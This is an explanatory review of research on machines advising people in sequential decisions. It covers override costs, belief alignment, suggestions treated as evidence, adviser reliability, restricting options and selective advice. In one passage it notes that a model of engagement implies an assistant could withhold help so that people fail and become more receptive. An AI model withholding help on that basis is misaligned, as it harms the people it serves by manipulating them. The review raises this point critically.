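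The simulated person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. The experiment sets k to 7.5. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and the vegan meal, two steps further on, is worth 10. Ten steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 0.08 (6/76) to the person and the meal 0.11 (10/91). One step before the shop, the doughnut is worth 0.71 and the meal 0.43, so the person now prefers the doughnut. The machine reduces a reward by the same percentage for each step of delay, so it ranks the meal higher throughout.

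In this example, a detour can succeed where the direct route fails because the person expects to lose less by accepting it. Near the shop, the person expects to lose 0.28 by driving on, so they will override the machine unless the override cost is at least that high. Ten steps earlier, a detour that adds two steps reduces the value of the meal from 0.110 to 0.094, a loss of 0.016. If the override cost is between these two losses, the person will accept the detour but override the direct route. The experiment had a different layout and rewards, and its thresholds were as follows:

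| Override cost | What the machine could achieve |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The person overrode whenever they disagreed and still stopped for a doughnut |
| About 0.21 to 0.4 | The person rejected the direct route but accepted a detour two steps longer |
| From 0.4 | The person accepted the direct route to the vegan restaurant |

In the middle range of discounting, the machine first proposed the direct route and the person overrode it. The machine then updated its model of the person and proposed the detour on later trips. Simulated people who discounted the future only slightly agreed with the machine and never overrode it.

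### When one side is wrong about the world

The second experiment used a task from the predecessor, in which the decision-maker collects food that appears at random and maintains a shelter that sometimes collapses. Every move has a 10% chance of failing, but the person thinks that ordinary moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal ones always fail, so they avoid useful shortcuts. Overriding the machine reduces their reward by 0.05, while finding food adds 1.

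The machine inferred the person's model within about 10 of the 100 steps. It consistently did better than the person alone and than a machine that ignored the person's views, because it found situations in which the person would allow a diagonal move. Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the person's was right and the machine's was wrong. The machine learned to avoid overrides, each of which carried a penalty of 0.2, and eventually did about as well as the person.

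In the swapped version, the machine kept its incorrect model of the task and learned only which proposals the person would accept. This worked because the person happened to be right. In the restaurant task with a low override cost, the same kind of learning led the machine to follow the person's mistaken route. Such a machine learns from overrides what the person will accept, which is worth imitating only if the person has good judgement.

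Overrides were useful even when both models were correct. The machine searched only a limited number of possible futures, so it chose imperfect actions that a person with the right plan could correct. In that version, the machine that took the person into account did about as well as the person alone, while the one that ignored the person did worse.

### Agreeing about the task but not the state

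In both experiments, the person and the machine could see the full state. If part of it is hidden, they may disagree on an action even when they have the same goals and observations, because they interpret those observations differently. The machine then has a belief alignment problem, since the person will judge its proposals by their own belief about the state.

Çelikok and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that collects rocks. The task comes from *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012). The rover knows where the rocks are but not which are good, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. In the version that *DESPOT* (2016) describes, collecting a good rock earns 10 and collecting a bad one loses 10. Moving and measuring earn and lose nothing, so the only drawback of measuring is the time it takes.

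Suppose the sensor works well at long range and the machine models this correctly, but the person considers distant readings almost worthless. The machine's best plan is to measure every rock from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones. The person would rather drive to each rock and measure it from directly above, where there is no noise. The rocks are far apart, so this wastes time.

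It can be hard to change the person's mind. Suppose a distant reading is right 95% of the time, but the person thinks it is right only 55% of the time. The machine and the person both start out 50% sure that a certain rock is good. By Bayes' rule, each good reading multiplies the odds that the rock is good by 0.95/0.05, or 19, for the machine, but only by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for the person. A bad reading divides the odds by the same factor, so the odds depend only on how many more good readings there are than bad ones.

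| Lead of good readings | Machine's belief that the rock is good | Person's belief that the rock is good | Difference between the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 60% | 0.49 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 73% | 0.31 |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.10 |

The machine's belief that the rock is good passes 90% after one good reading, while the person's passes 90% only when good readings outnumber bad ones by 11. On a good rock, with a sensor that is right 95% of the time, this takes about 12 measurements on average. The last column uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two beliefs are identical. The difference between the beliefs grows over the first measurements, because the machine's belief changes much faster, and shrinks only with later ones.

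### When persuasion takes longer than giving in

The override rule determines how strongly the person must agree with the machine's advice before they accept it. Suppose overriding carries a penalty of 1, and the machine proposes skipping a rock because a reading indicated that it was bad. The person had planned to visit the rock and collect it if it was good. If they believe it is good with probability p, they expect to lose 10p by skipping it, leaving travel time aside. They will therefore accept the advice only if p is 10% or less, which requires bad readings to outnumber good ones by 11. After one bad reading, they still believe there is a 45% chance that the rock is good, so they expect to lose 4.5 by skipping it and override the machine.

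If visiting the rock adds 8 steps to the journey, making the unnecessary trip is quicker than taking about 12 measurements to persuade the person. If the trip adds 20 steps, persuasion saves about 8, while a machine acting alone would save 19 by taking only one measurement. A higher penalty for overriding makes persuasion easier. With a penalty of 3, the person accepts once their belief falls to 30%, which takes a lead of only 5.

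Measuring from closer, a compromise like the restaurant detour, may not help if the person distrusts every reading except those taken directly above a rock, as Çelikok and colleagues point out. The person can also override any proposal to measure. If they expect to earn 10 from the rest of the trip and each step of delay reduces that by 5%, a measurement they consider worthless loses them 0.5. Someone with an override cost below 0.5 would override every such measurement, so the machine could never collect the evidence that might persuade them.

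The person in this example never learns how good the sensor is, although each visit to a rock would let them check an earlier reading. Suppose they initially thought the sensor was equally likely to be 55% or 95% accurate. If its distant readings turned out to be right for the first five rocks, their probability that it was 95% accurate would rise to 94%. A few early trips could then make them much quicker to persuade on later ones. Çelikok and colleagues leave this learning to future work.

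### A bound on how beliefs converge

Çelikok and colleagues derived a limit on how far apart the two beliefs can be, on average, after one more action and observation. Let D be the difference between the beliefs now, on the scale used in the table, and D′ the difference after the next step. Then

expected D′ ≤ (1 − α)D + 3γ√ε − (γD / (√2 log(1/μ)))².

The bound has three parts. The first is the present difference, reduced by any random change in the situation. The second allows for new disagreement, because the person misreads the observation. The third is subtracted, because an informative observation can correct a belief that is far from the truth. The other symbols have these meanings:

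- α is the *minimal mixing rate*, the smallest overlap between the possible futures of any two states. It is 0 when each state leads to a single definite next state. If every rock had a 20% chance of being swapped for a random one at each step, α for a single rock would be 0.2, and old disagreements would shrink by at least a fifth.
- γ is the *value of observation*, which runs from 0 when observations reveal nothing to 1 when they reveal the full state. For a sensor that is right 95% of the time about two possibilities, it is 0.9.
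- ε is the largest difference between the true probabilities of the observations and those the person assumes, measured in the same way as D.
- μ is a minimum probability that both beliefs give to every state, so neither side may ever rule a state out.

The first part cannot help with the rover. Rocks stay good or bad wherever the rover drives, so α is 0 and moving does not change either belief. A related result is that, in any task where each state leads to a definite next state and no two states lead to the same one, disagreement stays exactly the same until an observation arrives. If different states lead to the same next state, disagreement can disappear without an observation. For example, a mechanic and a program may disagree about which part of an engine is broken, but this no longer matters once the mechanic replaces the whole engine.

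Only measurements can therefore align beliefs about the rocks, but the bound does not guarantee that they will here. With accuracies of 95% and 55%, ε is 0.41 and the second part of the bound is about 1.73, while the third part is at most γ²/2, or about 0.41. The bound therefore allows the beliefs to move apart. It would guarantee some convergence with this sensor only if someone who underestimated the sensor's accuracy still put it at about 89% or higher, and only if the two beliefs were extremely different.

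### What the theory leaves open

The table shows the person's belief slowly approaching the machine's, so the bound is too loose to describe this case. The bound is also an upper limit, so it can guarantee that beliefs will get closer under favourable conditions, but it cannot prove that alignment is slow or not worthwhile in any particular task. Çelikok and colleagues base that claim on the structure of the rover problem. They call their analysis preliminary, and they did not simulate the rover or any other task with a hidden state.

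Several of the assumptions are also restrictive. The person and the machine must agree on how actions change the state, and the machine's model of the sensor must be correct. The policy that chooses actions must be fixed, but in practice the machine would choose measurements in response to the person's overrides.

The requirement that neither side rules out any state is also a problem, because a noise-free measurement from directly above a rock leaves no doubt about that rock. Çelikok and colleagues assume the requirement holds. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007), the source of much of the mathematics, ensures it by mixing a little uniform uncertainty into the estimated belief after every update.

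The bound also concerns the distance between beliefs, while an override depends on the decisions those beliefs lead to. If one person thinks a rock is 60% likely to be good and another thinks 99%, both may want to visit it, but people who think 9% and 11% could disagree about whether to skip it. A theory of when help is feasible would have to combine the bound with the override rule, and nobody has yet done so for the centaur model.

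### Planning around a person's hidden beliefs

Later work from Kaski's group has simulated tasks with a hidden state. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a forgetful person in a T-shaped maze. The person can look at an object in a room at the bottom and must then go to the matching object at one end of the top corridor. At every step, each memory of the object has some chance of vanishing. When that chance was 40%, the simulated person looked at the object for longer before leaving, and when it was 70%, they went back to check it. With no memory at all, they skipped the room and guessed.

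The machine inferred the rate of forgetting from the person's movements. After 45 steps, its average error had fallen by 90%. Unlike in the restaurant model, the person in this model chooses somewhat at random, so one odd move does not rule out a candidate rate.

Zhu and colleagues then let the machine do nothing, remind the person what they had seen for a small penalty, or suggest a direction for a larger one. It rarely intervened when the person's memory was good and gave more reminders when it was moderately poor. When memory was very poor, the machine mostly suggested directions, because the person was likely to forget a reminder at once. Unlike a reminder, a direction can help without bringing the person's belief closer to the truth. But the machine in this experiment knew the true state, so it never risked reminding someone of the wrong thing.

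Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, let the machine be uncertain about the state as well. They prove that it can keep separate beliefs about the state and the person without losing performance. If its model of the person is approximate, the possible loss is proportional to the error in predicting the person's actions.

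Dave and colleagues use the example of a factory machine with hidden faults and an operator who refuses to do minor repairs and loses motivation after a major one. Over 20 steps, an ideal plan with no operator earned a reward of 26.49. Recommendations based on a learned model of the operator earned 14.47, while those that ignored the operator's habits earned 0.73. When the researchers changed the rewards to discourage repairs, the operator's habits mattered less, and the two kinds of recommendation did about equally well, at 38.07 and 38.01. The researchers assume that the operator sees nothing the advising system misses, which excludes one of the main reasons for letting people overrule it.

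### When only the machine sees the danger

In the rover example, the person blocks good proposals. A person can also let through a proposal that the machine has evidence against. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a bracket will give way, but the operator cannot see this. The robot can go ahead or ask for oversight, and the operator can step in only if it asks.

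The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe pick is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, from going ahead. Because this is positive, she would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking would only reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls. She would have stepped in only if she had put the chance of a hazard above about 34%.

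The failure disappears if the operator treats the request as evidence of a hazard. Tong calculates that if the robot asks only when it detects danger, and the operator then stops it, the average value is 96 higher than if the robot always goes ahead. The example depends partly on which options the robot has, since a robot that could cancel its own action might not need to ask. Tong's model also leaves out any lasting effect of actions on the physical situation. The main open problem is the full POMDP, where a single request can affect the situation, both sides' later beliefs and the chances to correct later mistakes.

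### Evidence from real people

The people in the centaur experiments and in the work that preceded them were simulated, as were the forgetful walker and the factory operator. The results show that a machine can help people who behave as the model assumes, but not how many real people do. Çelikok and colleagues cite some supporting evidence, including experiments in which people sometimes did better with slightly worse advice because the best advice was too hard for them to follow.

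*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) comes closer to a direct test. In its model, a person's trust is a hidden state, and people intervene less as their trust grows. A robot can therefore choose an early action partly to build trust for later ones. The paper compares this robot with one that ignores trust, both online with recorded videos and in a laboratory with a real robot. The robot always succeeded in picking up the objects, so the experiments could not test whether people with more trust would still intervene when it was about to make a mistake.

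## How can a suggestion serve as evidence about what the adviser has seen?

Advisers usually recommend an action because of something they have seen, so a person who receives a recommendation can treat it as evidence about the state rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who is flying low and knows that another aircraft is to the left. An air traffic controller suggests a left turn. The pilot can ask when a turn towards traffic would make sense, and realise that there may be high ground ahead.

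### Working back from an action to a belief

Suppose a rescue team is looking for a hiker in one of two valleys and believes there is a 70% chance he is in the west one. A colleague in a helicopter radios that they should search the east valley, without saying why. Whichever valley a hiker is in, she recommends the right one 80% of the time.

In 100 such searches, the hiker would be in the west valley 70 times, and the adviser would wrongly recommend the east in 14 of those. He would be in the east valley 30 times, and she would recommend it in 24 of those. So when she recommends the east, the hiker is there in 24 of 38 searches, or 63%, and the team should go east.

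If the team had been 90% sure of the west valley, the same message would have lowered their belief only to 69%, and they should still search there first. But the message would affect what they do later. Suppose they then find a footprint that is three times as likely if the hiker went east. Their belief in the west valley falls to 43%, so they turn back. A team that had ignored the message would still be 75% sure of the west.

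### Suggestions as observations in a POMDP

Asmar and Kochenderfer apply this reasoning to a program that acts in a POMDP while an adviser watches. The adviser has the same goal and can suggest one action at each step, but cannot act. After each step, the program calculates

new belief in a state ∝ P(suggestion | state) × P(observation | state, last action) × predicted probability of the state,

where ∝ means that it then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the usual POMDP update with one extra factor, the probability that the adviser would make this suggestion in that state.

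The program has no record of the adviser's past suggestions from which to estimate this factor. It uses its own plan instead, working out what it would do if it knew the state for certain. Asmar and Kochenderfer try two versions:

- The *scaled rational* adviser suggests the program's own best action for the true state with probability τ, and otherwise picks another action at random. The colleague in the helicopter fits this description, with τ = 0.8.
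- The *noisy rational* adviser suggests an action with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, the adviser suggests each a third of the time when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and when λ is 5, the adviser almost always suggests the best action.

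They tested the method in two simulated tasks. In Tag, the program chases an opponent it can see only when both are in the same square. Each move loses 1 point, a successful tag earns 10 and a failed one loses 10. The other was the rover problem, here with four rocks and a 1-point penalty for each use of the sensor. The adviser knew the full state. The table counts only suggestions that differed from what the program was about to do.

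| How the program uses suggestions | Tag: reward | Tag: suggestions | Rover: reward | Rover: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Obeys all of them | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Obeys half of them | −6.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Updates its belief, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Updates its belief, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 3.2 |

A suggestion to head for a particular corner is evidence that the rock there is good, so a rover that updates its belief does not need to be told again at every step. It needed a third as many suggestions as a rover that simply obeyed, although obedience works perfectly when the adviser knows everything. For the same reason, updating beliefs also helped in Tag when only some of the suggestions got through. The advantage over obedience was larger when the advice was poor. Programs that updated their beliefs could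 still do better than an unassisted program when more than half of the suggestions were random.

### Advisers who are unsure themselves

The update treats each suggestion as if it came from someone who knew the state, but real advisers act on beliefs. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested an adviser who was certain about the good rocks but gave each bad rock a 50% chance of being good. Obeying this adviser earned 16.0, while the programs that updated their beliefs earned 15.1 to 15.4. The programs probably earned less because, when the adviser suggested visiting a rock it was unsure about, they counted the suggestion as evidence that the rock was good.

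Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, remove the assumption that the adviser knows the state. The receiver lists the beliefs the adviser could have reached from what they might have observed, and discards those that would have led to a different suggestion. Suppose an adviser starts out 50% sure that a rock is good and takes two readings, each 90% accurate. The adviser suggests collecting the rock if both readings are good and leaving it if both are bad. If the adviser suggests a third reading, the receiver can infer that the first two disagreed. Under the scaled rational model, the receiver would learn nothing from that suggestion, because an adviser who knew the state would never need another reading.

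Exchanging suggestions sometimes worked nearly as well as sharing every observation. In one task, two programs choose between doors, one of which hides a tiger, after hearing unreliable sounds. They earned a reward of 58.5 when they exchanged only suggestions, 59.5 when they shared every observation, and 34.3 when one program controlled both using only its own observations. In a harder task with two Mars rovers, the corresponding rewards were 19.8, 23.9 and 16.4, so suggestions achieved less than half of the gain from sharing every observation. Different beliefs can lead to the same suggestion. When the programs also reported which group of beliefs theirs belonged to, the reward rose to 23.9.

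This method needs more knowledge than a person usually has. The receiver must know the adviser's starting belief, what the adviser might have observed and how the adviser chooses actions.

### When the adviser's reliability is unknown

The rescue team knew that their colleague was right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that they think she is equally likely to be that reliable or to be guessing. They are 90% sure of the west valley, and she recommends the east. Their belief in the west should fall to 83%, rather than the 69% it would fall to if they knew she was reliable. The probability that she is reliable should also fall, from 50% to 34%. If they later find the hiker in the east, that probability should rise to 62%. A confident receiver can therefore learn to distrust a good adviser, at least until the outcome is known.

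*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) builds this reasoning into the POMDP by making the adviser's reliability, λ, part of the hidden state. The program assigns probabilities to five values of λ, from 0 (random) to 10 (almost always right), and updates them together with its belief about the task. One version assumes reliability never changes, while another assumes a 5% chance at each step that it has switched to a different value, for instance because a human adviser is tired.

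Programs that learned the adviser's reliability did about as well as programs given the true value. With eight rocks and a fairly unreliable adviser (λ = 1), a rover with no adviser scored 21.6, and rovers that learned the reliability scored 23.3 to 23.6. A rover that wrongly assumed λ = 5 scored only 15.0, so overestimating the adviser's reliability was worse than having no adviser. When the adviser in Tag became less reliable partway through, the program that allowed for change recovered quickly, while the one that assumed constant reliability adapted slowly.

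#### Choosing when to ask

In another set of experiments, the program received a suggestion only if it used a turn to request one. Without advice, it averaged −10.8 per round of Tag. With the best adviser, the program that assumed constant reliability requested about three suggestions per round and averaged −7.1. With a random adviser, the same program soon stopped requesting them and averaged −11.3. A program that assumed with certainty that the random adviser was good made nearly 22 requests per round and averaged −15.0.

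With the random adviser, the program that allowed for changes in reliability kept testing the adviser, requesting advice almost six times per round, and averaged −12.6. It would have done better if it had stopped requesting advice, but then it could not have detected any improvement in the adviser.

The rover with four rocks had the opposite problem. Each question carried a penalty of 1, and rovers that were unsure of the adviser's reliability never asked, even when the adviser was excellent, so they never found out how good it was. A rover that assumed from the start that the adviser was good earned 11.8 with the best adviser but only 3.2 with a random one, while a rover that did not ask earned 10.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the refusal to ask as rational given the penalty and the rovers' initial beliefs. A good adviser may therefore need to offer some suggestions without a penalty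 before anyone will accept a penalty for more.

The method tolerated an adviser that did not fit its model, one that gave a direction only when the opponent in Tag was near certain walls and the program was not. With this adviser's help, the program that allowed for change averaged −7.4. But the lowest reliability in the model is random advice, so the program cannot represent an adviser who is consistently wrong or trying to mislead it. The 2022 version has the same weakness, since a hostile adviser could shift the program's beliefs toward whatever would justify the bad suggestions.

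### What carries over to a human receiver?

In all these simulations, the machine receives the advice. Bayes' rule is the same when a person receives it, but the person may find it harder to judge when the adviser would make a given suggestion. The program used its own plan to work this out. A doctor advised by a machine can similarly ask, "What would a patient have to be like for me to recommend this?" The answer could be wrong if the machine's goals differ from the doctor's, or if it recommends a drug because of a pattern that no doctor would recognise.

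People track how trustworthy an adviser is. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, participants rated advice as 75% helpful during a stable phase and 50% helpful when its quality was changing quickly. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* found that people gave more weight to advisers who were consistently helpful. Unlike the programs, participants in this line of research also had to consider that an adviser might want to mislead them.

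People are less good at using what they have learned. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. After answering, they saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. The researchers compared their final answers with those of a Bayesian model that had the same information.

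In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. On average, people moved 36% of the way towards the advice, close to the 39% that *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found across 129 datasets. About 50% would have been right, because the advisers were as accurate as the participants. The best adviser was 20 points more accurate than the participant. It raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but they still finished 12 points below the Bayesian model. They noticed that this adviser was better than they were, yet gave its answers less than half the weight.

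In the second experiment, people saw figures for their own and the adviser's accuracy and confidence before they began, but they still made the same kinds of mistakes. This suggests that telling people how reliable a machine is will not be enough alone. The advisers estimated the state rather than recommending actions, so the experiments do not show how well people can infer what an adviser has seen from the action it recommends.

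### Inferring what a person remembers

A machine can also use a person's actions as evidence about what that person believes. In the T-shaped maze that Zhu and colleagues studied, someone who remembers the object goes to the matching end, while someone who has forgotten may guess. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the person remembers. If the person goes the right way, the machine should raise its estimate to 75%, since a guess would also be right half the time. If the person goes the wrong way, they must have forgotten, assuming they never make mistakes when they remember.

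The machine has to infer how quickly the person forgets and what they remember now. For each of many possible rates of forgetting, it simulates many possible memories. After every move, it gives more weight to the combinations of rate and memory that made the move likely. When a simulated memory loses an observation, the machine recalculates the person's belief from the observations that remain, because losing an old observation changes what the person should conclude from the rest.

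Different rates can produce similar behaviour. In one simulation with a true rate of 40%, the machine could not at first distinguish 40% from 60%, and it needed more moves to identify the correct rate. Inference was slower when the person behaved more randomly. After 100 steps, the average error across all the rates tested was less than one percentage point.

This accuracy depends on favourable assumptions. The machine knew how the maze worked, saw what the person saw and knew in general how their memories faded. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that people always believe a reminder, and accept a suggested direction only when they are very unsure. A real person may misremember the object instead of forgetting it, or reject a reminder because they are confident in a false memory.

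### When both have seen the same evidence

The updates in the 2022 and 2025 methods assume that, given the state, the adviser's suggestion is independent of the receiver's observations. If the adviser and receiver have seen the same evidence, the update counts it twice, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

To avoid this mistake, the receiver has to ask how likely the suggestion is, given both the state and what the receiver has already seen. This correction does not always make advice less persuasive. Suppose the rescue team starts out undecided and finds a map that points to the west valley. Such maps are right 80% of the time. Their colleague has seen the map and two other clues, each also right 80% of the time and independent of the rest. She recommends whichever valley most of the three favour, which makes her right 89.6% of the time.

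| Her recommendation | Team's belief in the west if they assume independence | Correct belief in the west |
|---|---|---|
| West | 97% | 91% |
| East | 32% | 20% |

Her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the map contributed to it. If she disagrees, both of her other clues must have pointed east to outweigh the map, which makes her disagreement stronger evidence.

Repeated advice causes the same problem in a series of decisions. If a colleague who is right 80% of the time gives the same advice four times without seeing anything new, a team that treats each message as independent evidence will go from undecided to 99.6% sure. Asmar and Kochenderfer avoided part of this problem, apparently by accident. To save computing time, their program did not update its belief when a suggestion matched the action it had already chosen. An adviser with the same belief as the program therefore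 had no effect on it. But the shortcut also discards useful confirmation from advisers who have seen something different.

The 2024 method can also count a shared starting belief twice, because it usually combines two beliefs by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. If both sides start out 20% sure that a rock is good and neither observes anything, the combined belief falls to 6%. Asmar and Kochenderfer also describe an exact version that works out what the adviser probably observed and adds those observations to a single starting belief, but it takes more memory and computation.

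People partly allow for advisers sharing the same evidence. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, describes an experiment by Whalen and colleagues in which people trusted three informants more when each had separate evidence than when all three relied on the same piece, but gave the shared evidence too much weight. In another experiment by Gonzalez, people discounted an informant who had the same information as they did. Yousif and colleagues found no such discount when several newspaper articles relied on one expert, although readers may have taken the repeated coverage as a sign that the expert was good.

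An adviser who reports an observation instead of recommending an action makes it easier to tell whether the person being advised has seen the same thing. If a passenger says "there's a car on the left" instead of just "brake", the driver can tell whether they have both seen the same car. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of message with simulated cars at a junction. When nearby traffic was hidden from one car's program, only 86% of runs ended without a collision. The researchers then added the missing car to the program's internal representation, which helped it avoid collisions while still deciding for itself when to stop.

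## What should the machine tell the person, and when should it stay silent?

Every form of help leaves some of the work to the person, but the amount varies. A passenger who tells the driver there is a car on the left leaves the driver more to work out than one who says to brake.

| What the machine does | What the person still has to work out |
|---|---|
| Removes the worst options | Which of the remaining options is best |
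| Recommends an action, always or only sometimes | Whether to follow the recommendation |
| Signals that a decision is important | What to do |
| Points out facts | What those facts imply, given everything else |
| States its confidence | How much weight to give it compared with their own |
| Decides some cases alone | How to decide the other cases without help |

### Limiting the options

People are often poor judges of when to follow a recommendation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of help that does not require this judgement. A program scores every possible action, and the person has to choose from those with high scores. In the test, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which fire spreads through a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the program greyed out the burning squares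 with low scores, and the player chose one of the others to put out.

The limit is a number between 0 and 1. The program rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst 0, then allows every action whose score is within the limit of the best. If three squares score 1, 0.95 and 0.6, a limit of 0.1 allows the first two and a limit of 0.5 allows all three. Players can choose any action when the limit is 1, and only the program's first choice when it is 0. The program also adds a little randomness to the scores so that a small change in the limit has only a small effect on average results.

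This smoothness makes it possible to find the best limit by trial. The search splits the range in half, and people play at the midpoint of each half. It then discards any part with clearly worse results, splits each remaining part in half and repeats with more games. This can take many games. One search simulated from the researchers' records used 30,000, although people had played only 16,000.

The best limit was about 0.1. With it, players did 29.65% better than people choosing freely and 2.31% better than the program alone, measured by how many squares caught fire. The players and program achieved synergy even though the machine alone was much better than people, a condition under which pairs usually fail to achieve it. Straitouri and colleagues identified the best limit from the same results, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage, but several other limits also produced synergy.

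Because the range includes both complete freedom and complete automation, the best limit cannot do worse on average than the person or the program alone. But the same limit applies in every situation. A firefighter who knows the wind is about to change might need a square the program has greyed out. The experiment did not test this, because both the players and the program saw the whole forest.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

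Another approach leaves every option open but gives advice only some of the time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, studied people who estimated how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. In data from an earlier experiment, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as an algorithm's 66% of the time. In about a third of the cases where a person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's less accurate.

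Noti and Chen trained a second program to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate. It predicted whether the algorithm's estimate or the person's first estimate would be closer to the truth, using both estimates and the details of the case. They then asked 1,096 people to assess 50 defendants each. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
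|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always, after making their own | 0.770 |
| When the second program predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than their own | 0.825 |

Selective advice helped people more than constant advice, although it showed them the estimate only 37% of the time. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the main measure, and people with selective advice did not beat it. They did beat it on a second measure, 1 minus the plain error, scoring 0.62 to the algorithm's 0.60 or so, but that measure rewards extreme answers. About 30% of defendants in the data broke their terms, so answering 0% every time would score about 0.70, higher than any group in the experiment. On the main measure, answering 30% every time would score about 0.79, close to the algorithm's score. Much of the benefit of advice may have come from correcting poor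 guesses about a difficult question.

Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If we count estimates above 30% as "high risk", people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. The better kind of advice therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is.

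People who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them. Without advice, people put the risk at 0% in 10.5% of their estimates, and these were more accurate than the rest. The algorithm never estimated 0%, and people with constant advice almost stopped doing so, even in their first estimates. People with selective advice still did so 11.0% of the time. Constant advice can therefore remove some of the differences that make it useful to combine a person with a machine.

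### Why constant advice can lose its effect

People may also stop paying attention to advice. In the group that saw advice at random, those who happened to see it more often responded to it less (correlation −0.29). *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models how this could happen, using a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's *engagement*, the probability that they will follow the next piece of advice. The machine observes only whether the situation is familiar to the person and whether they decide correctly.

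In this model, the machine's advice is always right, but engagement falls by 30% whenever the machine advises a person who would have been right anyway. Engagement rises by 30% of its distance to 1 when advice prevents a mistake, or when the person makes a mistake after ignoring advice or receiving none.

Suppose a fully engaged driver always parks correctly at home. Four unnecessary warnings there reduce engagement from 100% to 24%. The driver then visits an unfamiliar garage, where they would be right only 30% of the time without help. With a warning, they now make the right decision 47% of the time, compared with 100% if the car had given no warnings at home.

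Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations. A program that planned ahead gave no advice in the familiar ones and led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. When the situation changed at random, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, in the same order. Silence was useful because people needed little help in familiar situations. If they were right 90% of the time in those situations, planning ahead still led to 82.5% correct decisions, compared with 80.6% for constant advice. If they were right only 80% of the time, the program gave advice every time.

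The model has not been compared with real people's behavior, and real advice is sometimes wrong. The model also implies that letting someone fail makes them more receptive, which could lead an assistant to withhold help. The correlation in Noti and Chen's experiment supports the idea that frequent advice has less influence, but it does not single out unnecessary advice as the cause.

A machine that helps only when asked avoids unwanted interruptions, but it may stay silent when the person needs it most. In an experiment described in UC Irvine's *Walking the Line*, people were poor judges of when to use a deliberately annoying assistant.

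### A recommended move or a warning?

The machine can recommend an action or only signal that a decision is important. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared these approaches among about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, players saw the best move at certain critical moments. In others, they learned only that the moment was critical, and in the rest, they got no help.

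Both kinds of help were better than none. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but players made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. The researchers think that the recommendation interrupted their thinking and reduced their effort. After a warning, players thought more carefully, and their later moves were also stronger. For expert players, warnings provided more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves. Novices gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a position is critical does not help a player who cannot find the right move.

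The recommended move may also contribute to later mistakes. An engine chooses the best move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. Suppose one move wins with perfect play, but a club player who makes it wins only 45% of the time. If the same player would win 60% of the time after a simpler move, the simpler move is better advice, even though it is weaker under perfect play.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built a program that chooses moves in this way. They trained models on large numbers of online games to predict how players of different strengths would continue from a position and how the game would end. The value of stepping in is then

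expected result after the suggested move − expected result if the person chooses,

assuming in both cases that the person plays the rest of the game as usual. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, these interventions significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, they worked as well as the engine's moves.

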